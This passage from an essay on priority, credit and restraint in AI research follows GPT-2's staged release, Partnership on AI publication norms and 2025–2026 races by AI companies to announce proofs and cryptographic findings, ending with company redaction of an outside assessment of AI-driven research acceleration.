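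One of the replicators was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, written in June 2019, he described spending about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money on the project, with Google providing most of the computing power for free. He planned to release the full-sized model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. After reading the responses and talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided against it, and described the decision as mostly symbolic, a gesture of cooperation. By then he had admitted in an *Addendum* that his evaluation was flawed, and his model had turned out to be significantly weaker than OpenAI's.

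Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released a 1.5-billion-parameter model, described in *OpenGPT-2*, after OpenAI's August release and before its final one. The students had never worked on language models. They adapted Grover's code and estimated that training would cost about $50,000 at cloud-computing prices. They wanted other researchers to be able to build on the model, and they argued that large models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. They also wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce, when many people could reproduce it.

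These accounts are mainly about access and showing that withholding was futile. Credit probably played some part. Leahy pointed out that one of his smaller models was technically the largest GPT-2 publicly available, and the Brown team got attention that a third or fourth release would not have. But nobody could win credit for inventing GPT-2, because OpenAI already had it. As Romero complains, the priority rule gives researchers little reason to repeat a published result, yet more than five groups repeated this one. Some presumably wanted the model for their own products.

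OpenAI's restraint had little effect on its claim to the discovery, because it published the paper, the benchmark records and samples of the model's text, and held back only the full model. Szilard had asked Joliot's team to give up much more by withholding the result itself. The GPT-2 paper earned OpenAI the credit, but it also made it easier for rivals to replicate the model by showing that enlarging a known kind of model worked.

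### Arguments over the delay

Some critics thought OpenAI had gained from withholding the model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted whether "all the fanfare was warranted". If the announcement got more attention because OpenAI described the model as too risky to release, restraint may even have increased the credit OpenAI received. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it would also justify practising on a harmless model.

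Withholding the details also made the science harder to check. The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators without success, and could not find out whether it had filtered its web pages as OpenAI had. Leahy had to guess at parts of the training procedure. Nobody outside OpenAI could fully assess how the two replications differed from the original.

Outside commentators disagreed about the danger. One day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made a case for releasing the model but left open whether OpenAI had been wrong. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. It acknowledged that people had already faked media with tools such as Photoshop, but argued that faking had never been so easy and that people had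 never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Clark returned to the question five years later, after he had moved to the AI company Anthropic. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that Clark compared it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By then, Willison notes, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20, compared with the Brown team's $50,000, so a delay that relied on the cost of copying could not have lasted long.

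Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before it released the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights after 12 days, whereas useful research on social harms generally takes weeks to years.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, an organisation of AI companies, academics and other groups, had been discussing publication norms with OpenAI since 2019. These norms are shared expectations about what AI research to publish, when, in what detail and after what review. In May 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations in a white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*.

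| For whom | Recommendation | Probable effect on credit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | State a paper's contribution, purpose, likely consequences and computing needs | Little |
| Individual researchers | Discuss consequences with colleagues throughout a project | Little |
| Research leaders | Review consequences early, before publication is near | Little, unless the review causes delay |
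| Research leaders | Commend researchers who identify possible harms | Some recognition for caution |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors have considered consequences | Could affect which papers get accepted |
| Conferences and journals | Send risky papers to a separate panel of experts | Could delay, redact or block a paper |

According to the white paper, machine-learning researchers are under growing pressure to publish as fast as possible "to beat others to it", which lowers the quality of papers and leaves less time to think about harm. The paper also suggests that researchers may keep quiet about risks because a review could delay their work and let someone else scoop them. Structural biologists greatly overestimate the danger of being scooped, and AI researchers may too, but even an exaggerated fear can keep researchers quiet about risks.

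Of the recommendations, commending cautious researchers most directly creates a new kind of credit. Laboratory heads can reward them with praise and promotion, but most of the esteem awarded under the priority rule comes from the rest of the field. The separate panel would instead increase the disadvantage of restraint for an author whose paper it delayed, unless the author could keep the original date.

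The Partnership also worried that authors would hide serious risks to get their papers accepted, so it advised against judging a paper's danger only from the authors' own description. It wanted more thorough discussion from authors who claimed larger advances, and thought some might play down their contribution as a result. That seems less likely than hiding risks, since those authors would give up credit.

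A companion page on the Partnership on AI's website deals with dates more directly. It suggests that a researcher who wants to delay a paper could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can feasibly work out the paper from the hash, but once the researcher releases the paper, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that the paper existed when the hash was published. Alternatively, a trusted journal could keep the paper and vouch for its date. Both are modern versions of the sealed manuscript, and the second closely resembles Szilard's plan.

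A hash proves that someone had a particular text on a particular date, but not that the text was right. Someone could hash two papers with opposite conclusions and later reveal only the correct one, so a register would have to record everything that each person files. If a rival publishes openly before the hashed paper is revealed, readers will already associate the discovery with the rival. Rubin and Schneider's cases suggest that an earlier date does not always win back the credit.

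The same page proposes that authors ask a conference to accept a paper but delay publishing it, and keep a log of such papers to show employers. This would particularly help junior researchers, who have the most to lose from a gap in their record. Another option is "evented release", in which a researcher holds back a result until some event occurs, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. This would protect most of the researcher's credit, but it would end the restraint just when a rival appeared, and rumours could lead two cautious teams to publish in response to each other.

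Researchers at the Partnership's meetings disagreed about how responsible they were for the consequences of their work. Some thought they should concentrate on scientific progress and leave the consequences to others. Some felt responsible but did not know what to do, and those who wanted to act disagreed about how to balance openness against possible harm. People who attend such meetings are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so these discussions are evidence of the range of opinion but not of how common each view is.

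In 2020, a year before the white paper appeared, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impacts. The requirement confused people, and some authors described only the benefits of their research while others described only the risks. In 2021 the conference introduced a checklist that covered negative social impacts along with reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. The Partnership welcomed it but noted that few conferences asked for anything similar.

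Neither the statement nor the checklist protects an author who decides to wait. Authors completing them think about harm shortly before a deadline, when most of the work is finished and a rival may be submitting to the same conference. The Partnership also pointed out that some AI research bypasses peer review, and a conference that rejects a dangerous paper can do little if the authors have already posted it as a preprint.

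## Preprints, company secrecy and races to announce in 2025 and 2026

AI researchers usually claim a result by posting a preprint on arXiv, a free online repository. Its moderators screen papers but do not peer-review them, and the site records the date of every version. Companies also announce results on their own blogs or post papers on the code-sharing site GitHub. A blog post reaches more people, but it often leaves out what a rival would need to check the claim.

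For a mathematical result, the author can add a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. This weakens Romero's objection that nobody knows whether the first result is right. However, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, formal proofs are very sensitive to how their authors state the theorem, and checking that the statement is right often takes a human expert.

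Conferences partly protect authors who come second. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, told reviewers for its 2025 meeting that authors did not have to compare their work with papers published in roughly the previous four months, and could be excused for not knowing about papers that existed only as preprints. Like scoop protection at a journal, this policy helps a late paper get accepted, but readers may already have credited whoever posted first.

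### The Olympiad announcements of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists had graded the answers for the company. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, after the contest's coordinators had marked its model's work.

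Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company had waited because the organisers had asked laboratories to hold their results until experts had verified them and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI said his company had not been working with the organisers, but that he had told one of them about the announcement beforehand and OpenAI had waited until the closing ceremony was over, as that organiser asked. The two men may have been describing different requests.

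OpenAI got the first headlines, but outsiders had confirmed DeepMind's score. The contest's problems already had solutions, so the companies were competing more for publicity than for priority of discovery in Merton's sense. The organisers wanted the delay for the students' sake, not to prevent harm, but the episode is still discouraging for anyone who hopes laboratories will coordinate on something harder. OpenAI would have lost little by waiting a few days except the chance to be first, and there was no agreement that both companies understood in the same way.

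### Hundreds of proofs from an unreleased model

By the autumn of 2026, the companies' models were solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It gave no details of most of them. Like Galileo's anagrams, the announcement told rivals that OpenAI had results without revealing what they were, but a total, unlike an anagram, does not commit its author to a particular claim. Mathematicians also had little way of knowing whether the problem they were working on was already solved.

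OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They preferred to set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which advises companies but has no power over their decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), one of the members, stressed that the nine are unpaid and that, confidentiality aside, they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

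The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, gave advice on releasing results responsibly, but first asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models altogether. The group was concerned about understanding, because mathematicians expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, to have verified it and to take responsibility for it, and a person who prompts a model may be unable to do any of these.

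*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about a week later OpenAI published 722 papers written by a model it had still not released. Mathematicians struggled to cope with so many at once, according to *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company had announced results in September without showing them, then released this large batch in October. Both choices make sense for a company that wants to be first, because the priority rule gives no extra credit for releasing results at a pace others can absorb.

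OpenAI tried a third approach on 26 October. In OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organise groups that would make sense of them. The experts advised a different plan for each of three results:

| Result | Release plan |
|---|---|
| The Kakeya conjecture, on how small a space can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it | Publish at once and let mathematicians organise the work of understanding it |
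| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how fast computers can solve certain logic problems | Set up an outside group to interpret it |
| Existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics | Hold it back until outside experts decide how to release it |

According to IT之家, researchers interviewed by the news site The Verge were impressed by the results but annoyed by the procedure. Many wanted the whole field to get on with checking the results, and asked why OpenAI should choose who controlled access. OpenAI did delay the physics result, but it did so to have experts examine the work, and nobody involved suggested that the theorem was dangerous. OpenAI also announced the result before handing it over, so it claimed priority first and held back afterwards, as it had with GPT-2.

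Announcements like these could also cause earlier researchers to lose some credit, even when nobody has scooped them. The mathematician Hong Wang had won a Fields Medal earlier in the year, partly for proving the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, and OpenAI's model extended the result to all dimensions. A company's announcement reaches many people who will never read the older papers, and if Rubin and Schneider are right, some of them will credit the company with the whole result. Wang's credit seems secure because the medal came first, but a less famous predecessor would not have that protection.

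### Two near-ties

The second result in the table led to a priority race in the strict sense. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula with *n* variables. The hypothesis held that the time a computer needs in the worst case grows exponentially with *n* (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), within about a day. The expression 2^o(n) means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than *n*, which the hypothesis ruled out.

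Anthropic's paper appeared on Hexagon, a repository where contributors declare how they produced a text. Anthropic declared that AI wrote most of the paper and that humans understand only some parts of it. In a note on the paper's origin, Anthropic wrote that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. It also acknowledged that OpenAI's model had independently reached a similar result.

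The date of 16 October is a claim to early discovery, like Newton's against Leibniz. Outsiders cannot check it, and under the priority rule it should not count for much, since OpenAI published first. The date also means that Anthropic had the algorithm for ten days before making it public. Its researchers spent some of that time improving the presentation with Claude, so the delay may have been ordinary care. But the paper came out just after OpenAI's announcement, which looks like what the Partnership on AI had called an "evented release", triggered here by a rival's publication. If so, Anthropic was holding the paper back to polish it, and published when it did because OpenAI had announced.

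Four weeks later the order reversed. Anthropic posted a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, US time, and OpenAI posted one about four hours later, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). This is the algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. It means that some polynomials are easy to write down but cannot be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. Both companies supplied formal proofs. The arguments share some ideas but differ at several key steps, which suggests that neither company copied the other. It seems more likely that OpenAI already had a proof, or most of one, and published when Anthropic did than that it happened to finish on the same afternoon.

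Neither company appears to have lost much by coming second. Zhang put both in the headline, and Hill and Stein would expect a small penalty for such a close finish. A team that finished six months later would presumably have fared worse. Companies in this position have good reason to keep a finished paper ready, and less reason to spend another month making it easier to understand.

It is hard to say how far the companies wanted credit for its own sake. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both as preparing to sell shares to the public, and trying to convince investors of their growth while assuring governments that their models were safe. A famous proof advertises a model to investors and customers without revealing how to rebuild it. Both companies did roughly what a company seeking profit would do, publishing the theorem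 but keeping the means of producing more. A company seeking only scientific esteem would have less reason to hide how it trained the model. Safety could also justify keeping a model back. OpenAI said that month that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of skill in cybersecurity, and that it would at first offer the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities only to trusted testers.

The near-ties raise a more basic problem for academic mathematicians, because being first is weaker evidence of a person's ability if a model can produce the first proof. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October to discuss the future of their profession. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they concluded that the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work were changing quickly and that academic incentives had to change too. They suggested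 new practices for review and hiring, and wanted departments to credit people who take part in large collaborations. Such reforms could make hasty papers less useful to young researchers, but they would do little to slow companies, which don't depend on academic hiring decisions.

### What the companies keep to themselves

Companies also hold back research that their scientists want to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic could face a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Staff mostly attributed this to competition with other companies. The account relies on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot count the papers that the policy stopped.

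If the report is right, competition for credit favored publishing there, while competition for money favored secrecy. An embargo puts a paper's scientists at risk of being scooped but protects their employer's lead. The priority rule then promotes openness, as Merton thought, because it gives researchers a reason to argue with their managers, but that reason applies equally to dangerous papers.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic provided internal data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR called this access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between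 March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz regretted the loss of, among other things, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

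The desire for credit explains very little here, since Anthropic was not competing to be the first to describe its own training. Concern for safety and the pursuit of profit could each explain the cuts. If the data would help other developers move faster, publishing them could leave everyone less time to make powerful systems safe. Publishing them would also help competitors take Anthropic's customers. A company that cared only about its lead would have made much the same cuts, so an outsider cannot tell from the cuts which motive mattered more.

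An earlier omission is harder to explain as a way to avoid helping rivals. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where the company put its central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Stating the uncertainty more frankly would have taught a competitor almost nothing about how to train a model.

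The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR could reach that view only because it had seen the private report.

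People who favour more disclosure can cite this as a case where outside checking corrected the public's understanding. They can also argue that more readers might have helped, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. But Anthropic might have refused access altogether if METR had insisted on publishing everything. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them, and thinks Congress should subpoena the full version. That seems sensible, because legislators can examine a company's evidence without every competitor seeing it too, although they would need expert help to understand it.

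### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which each company published (Anthropic, 2026), that they had both found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

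The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards that NIST, the US standards agency, has approved to withstand quantum computers, so the remedy is to switch to those. Both companies brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Secrecy is clearly useful here because each month of it gives other organisations more time to switch.

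Withholding the dates is unusual. Without them, nobody outside the companies can tell which was first, so the priority rule cannot be applied. The companies gave no separate reason for withholding them. They shared credit, as Darwin and Wallace did under an arrangement made by Lyell and Hooker, for a discovery whose content neither company had revealed. Some rivalry may have survived, since each company's copy of the statement puts its own name first.

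The best evidence that safety influenced this choice is how Anthropic handled less dangerous findings. In July it published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November it announced an attack on standards built for the quantum era. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Publishing would have earned the company credit in all three cases, but it held back the details only in the one where they could have done serious harm.

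Three cases are not many, and the third also differs from the others because the government took part in the decision. Governments may want to keep a weakness secret so that they can exploit it themselves. A company about to sell to banks and ministries would also damage its reputation if it published an attack that criminals then used. Safety, reputation and the state's interests were all reasons for silence, so we cannot tell from the statement whether the companies would have kept quiet for safety alone.

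Partial disclosure also caused problems. The National Security Agency, which protects the government's most sensitive networks, had called on 2 December for a faster switch, citing private reports from AI companies. Even security experts had trouble judging how serious the problem was, Caputo and colleagues write, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply amid the week's warnings. Publishing the details would have ended that uncertainty and let cryptographers everywhere check the findings, but it would also have given attackers the same information. The announcement gave attackers some help anyway, since people search harder for a weakness once they know it exists. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a reason to keep looking for weaknesses and to replace the old standards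 quickly, but not necessarily to publish an attack before people have replaced them.

All of these cases became public because somebody announced something. If a company finds a dangerous result and tells no one, or tells only a government, historians have no record of it, so they are least likely to see the most complete restraint. The same is true of results that a company hides to protect its profits. The public record therefore probably overrepresents races to announce, and it offers no way to estimate by how much. Anthropic's note about 16 October provides rare information about the time between finding something and announcing it. The companies have not published that information for the cryptographic weaknesses.
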